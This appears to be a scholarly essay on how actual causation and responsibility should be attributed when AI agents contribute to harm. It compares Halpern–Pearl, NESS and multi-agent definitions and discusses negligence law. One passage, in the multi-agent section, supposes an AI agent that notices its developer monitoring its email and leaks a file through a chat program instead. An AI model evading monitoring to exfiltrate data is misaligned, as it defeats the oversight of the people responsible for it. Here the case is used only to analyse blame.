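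Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each act is a cause in its own right, because these versions also let one give other variables values they did not have, subject to some further conditions. One can suppose that the technician never touched the siren, and then the outcome depends on the manager. Halpern sees some merit in both treatments. The newer one distinguishes cases in which either act would have sufficed from cases in which both were needed, while the older ones are closer to ordinary speech. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under the new definition. Anyone who uses the new definition to decide who is answerable should therefore include parts of causes, or once again neither the manager nor the technician will be answerable.

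The older versions gave some odd results because they allowed so many suppositions. When a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, these versions count each of the 17 votes as a cause of the victory. If a third candidate joins the ballot and gets no votes, they also count the two votes against the winner as causes, which the 2015 definition does not.

The definitions can also disagree when the outcome depends on quantities. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, a second dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 would have been enough, the two together are a cause and each is part of it. If it takes 80, only the first company is a cause under the 2015 definition, because the second company's 60 kilograms made no difference. Under the older versions, the second company's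 status depends on whether the first could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Halpern thinks the law would usually count the second company as contributing, but is not sure what the right answer is.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) restates the three conditions so that they also apply without equations, provided there is some other way to represent what would have happened under the alternatives.

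### The NESS test and Beckers's alternative

To fix the but-for test, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985 that a condition is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. A set is sufficient if its conditions were all actually present and were together enough to produce the outcome. A condition is necessary to the set if the remaining conditions would not have been enough without it.

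The silenced panel and the power failure were together enough to spoil the medicine, but the power failure alone was not. So the manager's act is a cause, even though the technician's act and the power failure form a second sufficient set. The technician's act is a cause for the same reason. Both are full causes under this test, as they are under the older Halpern–Pearl definitions.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates Wright's test into causal models. A set of conditions is sufficient for a variable's value if the variable's equation yields that value whatever the remaining variables are. A cause can also work through a chain of such steps, so the test is transitive. For example, the advice was enough to make the manager act, and the manager's act helped to spoil the medicine, so the advice is a cause too. According to Beckers, Wright opposes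 counterfactual analyses of causation and is skeptical of definitions built on such equations. Beckers replies that these equations express the same thing as Wright's "causal law", and that using them doesn't require accepting a counterfactual definition.

The NESS test gives the right result about Suzy and Billy when both throw. But suppose Suzy keeps her rock and Billy breaks the bottle. Because she didn't throw, her rock didn't hit. Because her rock didn't hit, and Billy threw, his did. Each step passes the test, so Suzy's decision not to throw counts as a cause of the broken bottle. Similarly, in the cold store, if a technician is standing by to unplug the siren in case the manager leaves the alarm on, then a manager who leaves it on is a NESS cause of the spoiled medicine. This is a bad result for a rule about answerability, since it would hold someone answerable for declining to do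 harm.

Beckers therefore adds a condition about what would have happened otherwise. Under the *Counterfactual NESS* definition, an act is a cause if it leads to the outcome along some path, and at least one alternative to the act would not have led to the outcome along that path or any part of it. The manager who leaves the alarm on affects the medicine only through the technician. Silencing the alarm would have spoiled the medicine directly, and a direct path counts as part of the path through the technician because it has no intermediate steps of its own. So leaving the alarm on is no longer a cause. Suzy's throw in the original story is still a cause, because without it the bottle would have broken by a path that included Billy's rock hitting it, which the actual path did not.

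Beckers also has a counterexample to Halpern's 2015 definition. It adapts a case from Halpern and Pearl in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner with another gun. The 2001 definition wrongly counted A's loading as a cause of death, which was a reason for the 2005 revision. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers changes the case so that C shoots only because B doesn't. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, B's gun would have been empty, C would not have fired, and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so the 2015 definition makes A's loading part of a cause. Beckers thinks this is a mistake, because B's gun never fired in either version of the case. Under both NESS tests, A's act is not a cause.

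Suppose an AI agent sends the manager a code for silencing the alarm, the manager ignores it, and the technician unplugs the siren because the manager has done nothing. Under Halpern's definition, sending the code would be part of a cause of the spoiled medicine.

| Event | But-for test | Halpern's 2015 definition | NESS | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, with Billy's rock just behind | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
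| Billy's throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Manager silences the panel, technician unplugs the siren | Neither is a cause | Each is part of a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Suzy doesn't throw, Billy breaks the bottle | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| A loads the unused gun, C shoots because B doesn't | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

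The disagreements are narrower than the number of definitions suggests. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for tracing accidents among AI agents and robots, and proves that its method, which uses Halpern's definition, matches the NESS test on *monotone* models. These are, roughly, models in which adding another harmful act never prevents the harm. The case of the two people who cut the alarm is monotone, but the altered gun case is not, because B's shooting would have stopped C from shooting.

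More recently, Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, derived a definition from the uses of causal statements rather than from examples. People use statements about actual causes to learn how a system works, and they should allow for some error in their model of it. Beckers therefore considers simplified versions of the model with some links removed. An event is an actual cause if, in one of these versions, the outcome might have been different without it. In Suzy's case, one version removes the link from Billy's rock to the bottle. This leaves open what would have happened without her throw, so the bottle might have survived. The definition's verdicts are almost identical to those of an earlier definition by Beckers, but it also covers models in which the same conditions can lead to different results.

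### The choice of variables

All these verdicts depend on the model. If the model of the bottle had variables only for the two throws and the shattering, Suzy's and Billy's throws would be interchangeable, and Halpern's definition would make each one part of a cause. The variables for which rock hit distinguish the two throws.

Extra variables can change the verdict in the cold store too. Suppose the modeller adds three, for whether the manager alone silenced the alarm, the technician alone did, or both did. In fact both did, so "manager alone" and "technician alone" are false. If the modeller holds those two at false and removes the manager's act, "both" becomes false as well, so the alarm counts as working and the medicine survives. The manager's act is then a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is the technician's. If the modeller adds only the "technician alone" variable, the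 manager's act is still a cause by itself, but the technician's isn't even part of one.

Halpern works through the same pattern with a forest fire that has two sources, and defends it as a feature of the definition. He argues that people include a variable because they care about that aspect of how the outcome came about. This defence is reasonable for explaining a fire but weaker for deciding who is liable, because adding a variable doesn't change what the technician did.

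Whether the agent's advice is a cause can also depend on what the modeller includes. In the original cold-store case, there was about an 8% chance that the manager would have silenced the alarm without advice. If the model contains only the advice and the manager's act, then on such a night the advice made no difference and is not a cause. If the modeller also includes why the manager acted, the advice pre-empted the manager's own initiative, as Suzy's rock pre-empted Billy's, and is a cause.

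Adding a variable to a model can accidentally change whether someone counts as a cause. Beckers found that under one of the earlier definitions, Suzy correctly didn't count as a cause when she didn't throw, but she did once the model included the fact that her rock would hit only if her aim was good. The 2025 definition avoids this problem.

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) accept that there is some freedom in choosing variables, but think that once people have chosen suitable ones, the correct equations are a matter of fact. Two parties who agree on the variables can therefore test a disputed equation by experiment, at least in principle. They could also agree on the variables before anything goes wrong. In Du and Chen's system, the variables include every authenticated message between agents and every required message that nobody sent. This prevents anyone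 from leaving out an awkward message after an accident, although someone still has to list the required messages in advance.

### What people regard as normal

Even when two cases have the same equations, people may judge them differently. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an example in which a homeowner is away during hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers say the weather killed the flowers and the neighbour's neglect didn't, while others disagree. A definition that uses only the equations can't separate the weather from the neighbour, and can't explain why people who agree about all the facts still disagree about the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock cite several experiments in which people's judgments about causes depended on what they considered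 normal.

They reply by adding a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) had already proposed using only suppositions more normal than what actually happened. In the later version, the imagined world that shows the outcome's dependence on the cause must be at least as normal as the actual one. If the neighbour promised to water the flowers, a world in which the neighbour does so is more normal than the actual world, and the neglect counts as a cause. If the neighbour is a stranger, watering the flowers would have been unusual, and the neglect may not count. People can agree on the equations and still use different rankings. One event can also be more of a cause than another, and when people speak of "the" cause, they mean the best one.

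The ranking also removes some results that depend on an odd choice of variables. Suppose a railway engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would arrive either way. If the model has separate variables for the train being on the left track and on the right track, we can freeze "not on the left track" and undo the flip. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so under Halpern's definition, the flip is a cause of its arrival. But a train that vanishes when the switch points left is less normal than what happened, so the ranking excludes this supposition.

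Normality can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and in the cold store these could conflict. Suppose that company rules require the alarm to stay on, but managers silence it most nights. The world with the alarm on is then more normal by the rules, which makes the manager's act clearly a cause, but less normal by habit, so the act may not count as one. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open which considerations should count. That flexibility is useful for describing how people judge causes, but less useful for deciding who is answerable, because someone must first decide what it is normal for an AI agent to recommend.

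### When agents act repeatedly

Other agents respond to what an AI agent does. If we change an action but hold fixed the response it prompted, we may be imagining something that would never have happened. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this problem using a standard model in which several agents act in steps and each sees only part of the situation. An agent's *information state* is what it knows and remembers when it chooses an action.

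In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because the victim survives if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there. But the assassin would have seen the antidote in the wine and poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that taking normality into account doesn't fix this. If we rank the world in which poison and antidote end up in the same drink as less normal, because the assassin would never allow it, then the assassin's act isn't a cause either.

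If an AI agent notices that a developer is monitoring its email and leaks a file through a chat program, the developer is in the same position as the bodyguard. Under Halpern's definition, the decision to monitor email would be a cause of the leak, provided the developer could have monitored the chat program instead.

Their alternative starts from a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. An action in the set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information had the changes been made. Otherwise, it is only a *contingency*, a condition held fixed for the test. In the bodyguard's case, the smallest set contains only the assassin's choice of the wine, so the bodyguard is cleared.

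A second example shows what the contingency is for. An assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water, and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Saving the victim would have required preventing both the first poisoning and the second one that would have replaced it. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore the poisoning together with the later decision to leave the glass alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues count only the poisoning as the cause. They treat the later decision as a contingency because, without the first poisoning, the assassin would have seen clean water at the second chance. The result is the same under Halpern's definition.

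Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game used to test learning agents. In games with 12 actions, Halpern's definition usually treated at least two actions as parts of causes although the player would have had different information. Usually at least four of its 13 or more causes also involved unnecessary changes. Correcting both problems altered the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the method of calculation. So the choice of definition matters in ordinary play and not just in stories about poison. The results don't show which definition is right, since Triantafyllou and colleagues chose the two requirements because of such stories.

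If agents or their surroundings behave randomly, a further assumption is necessary because, as in the manager's case, observed frequencies do not determine what would have happened on a given occasion.

Some researchers call a group responsible for an outcome if the group caused it, and others if the group had a strategy to prevent it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) turns a causal model into a game and proves that the two ideas match for Halpern's definition, provided that everyone outside the group acts as the model prescribes. In the cold store, the manager alone could not have saved the medicine once the technician had unplugged the siren, but the two of them together could have. To cover pre-emption, the game must also keep the frozen variables fixed, because Suzy could not have saved the bottle on her own either. A group may also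 have had a strategy with no way of knowing about it.

Du and Chen have applied Halpern's definition to working AI agents. Their system first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, as Billy's rock never reached the bottle. It applies the definition to the remaining commands, then reruns the events without each supposed cause to check that the risk of harm falls. When teams of language models solved school mathematics problems, the system's errors in assigning responsibility were about a third of those made by a language model acting as judge.

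The system has practical limits. An exact rerun requires fixed model weights and a server that runs one job at a time. For models hosted on a company's remote servers, repeated reruns give only a statistical estimate. The system also analyses only recorded messages, so it would miss a phone call between the manager and the technician. Large incidents may be too slow to analyse, because each extra variable doubles the number of possible sets of variables to freeze. Halpern proved that even deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large causal model.

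### The causes that remain

Suppose there is no technician, and the manager would have left the alarm on if the agent had not given its advice. The advice, the manager's act and the power failure then all pass the but-for test. Halpern proved that any single event that passes this test is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, and Beckers proved the same for both NESS tests. So all three events are causes under all of these definitions. If the model includes the company's order to cut costs, and the medicine would have survived without that order, the order is also a cause.

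The definitions exclude bystanders such as Billy, and under them neither the manager nor the technician can use the other as an excuse. But they don't determine who among the remaining causes should answer for the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only agents' actions to count as causes, which excludes the power failure by stipulation. Du and Chen report separately whether each party broke a duty and whether the breach made a difference, so they can clear a party that caused harm while following the rules. That helps only if someone has already decided what duties an agent has when it advises a manager about a freezer alarm.

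## Whether responsibility fades along a causal chain

The tests for an actual cause set no limit on how far back the causes go. A large enough model of the cold store could include the manager's grandparents, since the manager would not exist without them, but few people would hold them answerable. Perhaps responsibility fades with distance, so that an agent answers fully for what it brings about directly and less with each step after that. Or perhaps distant effects only seem to matter less because most of them are improbable or depend on luck.

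### The paralysis argument

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) explores what follows if distant effects count in full. Most non-consequentialists, who think an act can be wrong even if it would have the best results, believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who believes this and takes long-run effects seriously should do as little as possible. They consider this conclusion absurd and use it to question the premises.

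Driving to a shop for milk slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them may conceive a child that day, and even a tiny change in timing will probably mean a different sperm and therefore a different child. Without the drive, that child and all the child's descendants would never have existed. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so a hundred extra motorists can expect about one fatal accident between them. Over the centuries, the trip for milk leads to many deaths that would not otherwise have occurred, and prevents many others.

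The two moral premises are that reasons against causing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen need the second premise because of cases like one from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a driver can save five people from the tide only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must not do this, even though driving on would actively help the five.

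MacAskill and Mogensen argue that letting people benefit matters as much as benefiting them yourself. In their example, you could use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or leave it for somebody else who will use it to save five. Clearly you should leave it. They therefore reject the idea of restoring the balance by also counting benefits for more when someone actively provides them.

The last premise is that nobody has more reason to expect distant harm after driving to the shop than after staying at home. Suppose that, on average, $H$ distant harms and $B$ distant benefits of equal size follow either choice. Someone who drives causes them, while someone who sits still merely allows them. Let each harm that a person causes count $k$ times as much as one they allow, with $k$ greater than 1, and let $b$ be the immediate benefit of the trip. The two options then score

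$$\text{drive: } b+B-kH \qquad\qquad \text{stay: } B-H.$$

Driving is better only if $b>(k-1)H$. If causing a death is just 10% worse than allowing one ($k=1.1$), and $H$ is 1,000 deaths, the trip for milk would have to save more than 100 lives.

*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that MacAskill and Mogensen never defend an asymmetry as strong as their argument needs. If most lives contain far more good than bad, the benefits of an act might outweigh its harms even when $k$ is large. But $B$ appears on both sides of the comparison above and cancels out, so the objection works only if we judge an act by its own harms and benefits, without comparing it with sitting still.

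### Cluelessness

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, avoid paralysis, but James Lenman argued in 2000 that they can have no idea which acts are right, because most of an act's effects are unforeseeable. G. E. Moore had suggested in 1903 that effects die away, like ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this reply in *Cluelessness*. If helping an old woman across the road changes which children are later born, the effects grow over time.

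Greaves uses a result about random walks to reject the other easy reply, that distant good and bad effects will roughly cancel out. If someone repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right, their average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 8 steps after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. Similarly, the total of many independent good and bad effects tends to move further from zero as they accumulate, and will easily exceed the value of helping someone across a road.

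Greaves concludes that we can't know which act will turn out better, but that we can still compare their expected results. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the two stories are equally probable, they don't change the difference in expected value between the acts.

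Lenman had objected to this kind of reasoning because it gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours one over another. That rule can contradict itself. For a book of unknown colour, it gives red a probability of one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that the contradiction affects only an unrestricted version of the rule, and that the statistics of medical trials depend on a similar assumption.

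Greaves also points out a limit to the reply. Some unknown effects have arguments on both sides instead of perfect symmetry. Distributing bed nets against malaria saves children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this change is good and that it is bad. Nothing justifies treating the two sides as equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that even Greaves's distinction between these cases and the symmetrical ones fails.

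In the cold store case, the agent's advice will change the manager's evening and perhaps, eventually, which people are born. By Greaves's reasoning, we can leave out these effects and still count the 5,500 that the advice adds to the expected loss. An agent with no long-range weather forecast escaped a penalty for rain in Dhaka for the same reason. But this reasoning doesn't help with paralysis, because equal expected harms and benefits cancel only if they have equal weight.

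### Ways out of paralysis

Lenman thinks that people should ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that no single probability threshold can determine which effects count as foreseeable. Suppose you are about to press a button that brings you a small benefit and has a chance just under the threshold of killing one person. If you then learn that it would kill a million people with that same probability, you should obviously reconsider.

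Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adds that the distant harms are foreseeable in one sense, because people can know that some will occur, though not whom they will affect or when. Someone who knows only that an unknown chemical will eventually turn into poison has a strong reason not to spill it into a well, however long the process takes.

The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) considers forbidding only harms that people intend or use as a means. This rule would avoid paralysis but would not explain why the driver in Foot's case must not run over the person on the path, whose death would be only a side effect of the rescue.

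MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another way out of the argument. If everything a person does aims to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, then the reasons for acting are as large as the distant harms. They admit that this would be extremely demanding. The Forum essay argues that it also wouldn't work, because an act that makes a long human future more likely also leads to all the harms that the additional people will suffer and inflict, and under the argument's own premises those harms count for more than the benefits.

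Unruh's own answer, which depends on risk, is the most promising. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall, she puts drivers at risk. If she instead swaps a rock that is already there for an identical one, the new rock will fall at a different moment and may hit a different car. If it does, Ann's act is a cause of the injury, but she has not put any driver at more risk than before.

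Unruh argues that the trip for milk is like the swap, because for any future person the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh explores the view that when an act raises nobody's risk of harm, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, $k$ in the formula above is 1, and any immediate benefit is enough to justify the trip.

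MacAskill and Mogensen have a counterexample to this kind of answer. A community could buy an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more patients on board. Everyone's chance of survival improves, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh replies that the purchase raises everyone's risk of one particular harm, being run over, and that a better chance of rescue doesn't cancel this. The reply depends on how finely one sorts harms, because the added risk disappears if all early deaths count as one kind of harm. Anyone who applied Unruh's rule to an AI agent would have to decide which harms can offset each other.

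On this answer, it doesn't matter how far the harm is from the agent's action. The advice in the cold store example counts against the agent because it raises the risk to the medicine, and it would still count if the damage took a year to appear.

### Chains that don't carry through

A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Christopher Hitchcock discussed this example in 2001 and credited it to Ned Hall. The example suggests that causation is not always *transitive*, meaning that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third.

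Let $R$ be 1 if the boulder rolls, $D$ be 1 if the hiker ducks and $V$ be 1 if the hiker survives. Then $D=R$ and $V=\max(1-R,\,D)$. If the boulder rolls and the hiker doesn't duck, the hiker dies, so ducking is a but-for cause of survival. The boulder's rolling is not, because the hiker also survives when $R$ is changed to 0. The hiker still survives if $D$ is held at 1 during that change, as Halpern's definition allows.

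Hall later distinguished two kinds of causation. In *production*, one event brings about another through a connected process. In *dependence*, one event would not have happened without the other. He held that only production is transitive.

Halpern gave conditions in 2016 under which but-for causation passes along a chain. One pair of conditions is that the middle event lies on every route from the first to the last, and that changing the first event could produce any alternative to the middle one. The boulder case fails to meet the first condition, because the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as prompting the hiker to duck. A variant of the cold-store case does not meet the second. Suppose the manager had already decided to silence the alarm, and a message from the agent only led the manager to do it by phone instead of at the wall panel. The message caused the use of the phone,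 and silencing the alarm by phone spoiled the medicine. Without the message, the manager would have used the wall panel and the medicine would still have spoiled.

These failures can excuse an agent, but they depend on how the events are connected, not on how many there are. The boulder's chain fails with only two links. When Halpern's conditions hold at every stage, the first event in a chain of a thousand links is still a cause of the last.

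### Shrinking probability

Suppose an agent's action starts a chain of ten events, each of which has a 0.9 chance of following the step before and can't happen otherwise. The action then leads to the last event with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The expected loss from the action already includes this reduction, so discounting the agent's responsibility further for distance would count it twice.

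Usually, later events could also happen without the earlier ones. Let $p_i$ be the chance of event $i$ if the previous event happened and $q_i$ its chance if not. If each event depends only on the one before, the first act raises the probability of the last event by

$$\Delta=\prod_i (p_i-q_i).$$

For the advice in the cold store, this gives $(0.6-0.05)\times(0.1-0)=0.055$, which again corresponds to an expected loss of 5,500. If the agent gives its advice to an assistant who passes it on with probability 0.9, the added loss falls to 4,950. If the assistant always passes it on, the added loss stays at 5,500, even though the chain is longer.

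The calculation changes after the harm has happened, because by then every link has held. If no event in the ten-link chain could have happened without the one before it, the first act certainly passes the but-for test. If each event instead had a 10% chance of happening without the one before it, the last event has a probability of about 55% with the first act and 45% without it. On the assumptions used earlier for the probability of necessity, the chance that the act made the difference is then only about 19%, compared with 89% for a single link. Responsibility can therefore fade along a chain even after the fact, because the harm could have come about in other ways. A single link with chances of 55% and 45% would give the same 19%.

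### Causation in degrees

The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) that causation itself comes in degrees, and that an act's contribution diminishes along a causal chain until none remains. On this view, the law's refusal to hold people liable for remote harms reflects a fact about causation, not only a policy choice.

The view fits many everyday judgments. Unruh observes that when a driver hits a pedestrian, we don't say that the driver's parents, or the doctor who once cured the driver, harmed the pedestrian. But their actions also didn't make this accident noticeably more likely at the time, so either distance or low probability could explain the judgment.

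MacAskill and Mogensen describe a case in which the causal chain is very long but the outcome is certain. A stage magician shows you a large box containing a machine with millions of mechanisms. Nobody knows how it works, but if you press the button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. Pressing it would plainly be killing that person, and the number of mechanisms doesn't excuse you. If causation weakened with each link, pressing the button would hardly count as causing the death.

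A reader of *The Paralysis of Deontology?* suggested that an agent should be held less responsible the more moves there are between its act and the final one. The blog's author replied that this would reduce responsibility far too much in the case of the box. Such a discount would also give an agent a reason to add the assistant to its chain. The number of links also depends on the model used, since "the manager silenced the alarm" can be one event in one model and several in another.

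Moore's defenders could reply that other causes usually join a chain, so the first cause contributes a smaller share of the outcome. That may be a good reason to hold the first agent less responsible. But the reduction would then depend on what the other causes contribute, and an agent that starts a long chain would get no reduction if no other causes joined it.

### Fragile links

In 1986 the philosopher David Lewis described writing a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. A disappointed rival moves elsewhere, people meet different partners, and eventually people are born and die who would otherwise never have existed. Lewis accepted that the letter is a cause of these deaths, but nobody would say that its writer killed anyone. He explained this by the many circumstances that had to be just right for the letter to have that effect.

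James Woodward developed the distinction between insensitive and sensitive causal links in 2006. A link is *insensitive*, or robust, if it would still have held in many other circumstances, and *sensitive*, or fragile, if it needed very particular ones. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, who therefore can't read. The link between skin colour and illiteracy is real there, but it would not hold in a fairer society.

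Fragility is different from low probability. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical drugs for an illness and two equally common background conditions. One drug cures 60% of patients in either condition. The other cures 100% in the first condition and 20% in the second. Both cure 60% overall, but the first drug is more robust.

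Four experiments tested whether robustness affects people's judgments. In the first, 102 people watched a player throw a dart that earned one, two or three dice. The player won if the dice totalled six or more. More dice gave more ways to win, and viewers rated the player more responsible for winning. But more dice also raised the chance of winning, from 17% with one die to 72% with two and 95% with three, so the higher ratings could be due to either robustness or the higher chance of winning.

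The second experiment compared footballers with equal scoring rates. Some curved their free kicks around a wall of defenders, and others shot straight at the wall and relied on a gap. Viewers rated the players who curved their kicks more responsible for their goals in two versions, with 22 and 46 participants, but the difference was not statistically significant in a third version with 20. Viewers may also have thought that a curved shot takes more skill.

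The last two experiments used an exam on one of two topics, chosen at random. After three days' study, a candidate who split the time between both topics had a 50% chance of passing, whichever came up. A candidate who studied only one topic had a 70% chance if that topic came up and a 30% chance if it didn't. Candidates with five days to study had a similar pair of options. The table shows the average ratings out of 100, from 20 students in the third experiment and 30 students for each question in the fourth.

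| Judgment | Studied both topics | Studied one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for passing (third experiment) | 69.8 | 52.8 |
| Studying caused the pass (fourth) | 63.6 | 76.4 |
| Responsible for failing (fourth) | 46.9 | 67.2 |
| Studying caused the failure (fourth) | 36.6 | 67.2 |

Candidates who studied one topic passed if they had picked the right one and failed otherwise. The fourth experiment also repeated the third's result about responsibility for passing. Grinfeld and colleagues think people judge causes by what actually came up, but judge responsibility by what the candidate could know beforehand. Passing after a lucky guess therefore earns less credit, even though the guess gave the candidate a better chance on the day.

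None of the experiments varied the length of a chain. A long chain often has more points at which things could have gone differently, which may be why length and fragility seem to go together. But a chain can also be long and robust, like the magician's box, or short and fragile, like a bet on one coin toss. The samples were also small, and Grinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the candidates who studied both topics were simply more effective.

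It is also unclear whether an agent should be penalised less for harm because the causal link is fragile. Suppose one piece of advice raises the risk of spoiling the medicine by 6 percentage points every night, while another raises it by 12 points on stormy nights and not at all on calm ones, and half of all nights are stormy. If the agent can't tell which kind of night it is, both pieces of advice add the same expected loss, so a designer has no reason to penalise the second less. If the agent can check the weather, the penalty for the second should be higher on stormy nights.

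The ratings for failure show the same pattern. Candidates who bet on one topic and lost were rated more responsible for failing than those who had prepared for both, though they were also more likely to fail on the topic that came up. The agent's advice in the cold store resembles that bet. Its link to the harm looks fragile because the harm required a power failure, but with the alarm silent, the medicine was safe only while the power stayed on.

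## Foreseeable consequences

Courts, like the participants in the exam experiments, take account of what someone could have known beforehand. In negligence law, a careless person usually pays only for *foreseeable* harm, meaning the kind of harm that someone in their position could have been expected to anticipate. This rule excuses the driver whose trip for milk leads to a stranger's death a century later, but not someone who presses the button on the magician's box, however many mechanisms are inside.

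### How courts arrived at the rule

In *Re Polemis* (1921), workers unloading a ship carelessly dropped a plank into the hold. The plank caused a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire, although it might well have dented something. The English court held that because some damage was foreseeable, the defendants had to pay for all the direct consequences of the carelessness, however unexpected.

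The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected this rule in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). Oil spilled from a ship in Sydney Harbour had drifted under a wharf where welders were working and caught fire. On the evidence, pollution was a foreseeable result of the spill but fire was not, so the wharf's owners could not recover the cost of the fire. Five years later, the Privy Council heard different evidence in a claim by the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire. It found that the fire was foreseeable even though it was unlikely, because a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk and nothing justified ignoring it.

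The New York case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) was about whether the victim was foreseeable. A railway guard accidentally made a passenger's package fall. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed a duty of care only to people it could foresee endangering, and she was not one of them. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty to everyone else, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, when it decides how far liability extends. The difference matters in practice because judges decide whether there was a duty, and a claim that fails at that stage never reaches a jury.

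In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy explored the hole and then knocked a lamp into it, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because a burn from one of the lamps was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but the way it comes about and its extent do not. Someone who carelessly causes a small burn therefore has to pay for the cancer that develops from it, even if only an unusually vulnerable person would have become ill.

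American courts use similar language. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites a Connecticut decision under which the injury must be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk".

### The risks that made the act careless

Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits a person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Suppose an adult hands a loaded gun to a small child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might have shot somebody. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the adult is not liable for it, even though it would not have happened if the adult had kept the gun.

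To apply this rule, one has to know why the conduct was careless. American courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a method called the Learned Hand formula after the judge who stated it in 1947. If $B$ is the burden, $P$ the probability of harm without the precaution and $L$ the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is careless when $B<PL$. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) recommends similar reasoning for deciding whether someone was careless to rely on an AI system.

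In the cold-store case, the advice to silence the alarm adds 5,500 to the expected loss. Suppose the agent could instead have recommended sending the alarm to the manager's phone for 200 a night, which would have been just as quiet and would always have saved the stock. Recommending silence was then careless, because the freezer might warm up unnoticed and spoil the medicine. If the manager slips on the way to the control panel and breaks an ankle, the advice is a but-for cause of the injury, but the rule excludes the injury because it falls outside that risk.

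### How detailed the description should be

Almost any harm can count as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how specifically one describes it. In *Re Polemis*, "damage to the ship" was foreseeable but "damage by fire" was not. Abungu expects the injured person's lawyer in an AI case to describe the risk broadly, and the developer's lawyer to describe the particular chain of events and call it too novel to predict.

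Courts have sometimes accepted very unusual chains of events as foreseeable. In a 1938 New York case that Abungu cites, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

Three descriptions of the loss in the cold store show how much depends on this choice. Suppose that the company also loses some stock to breakages on 20% of nights, whatever anyone does about the alarm, and that lorries hitting power lines cause one in 500 power failures.

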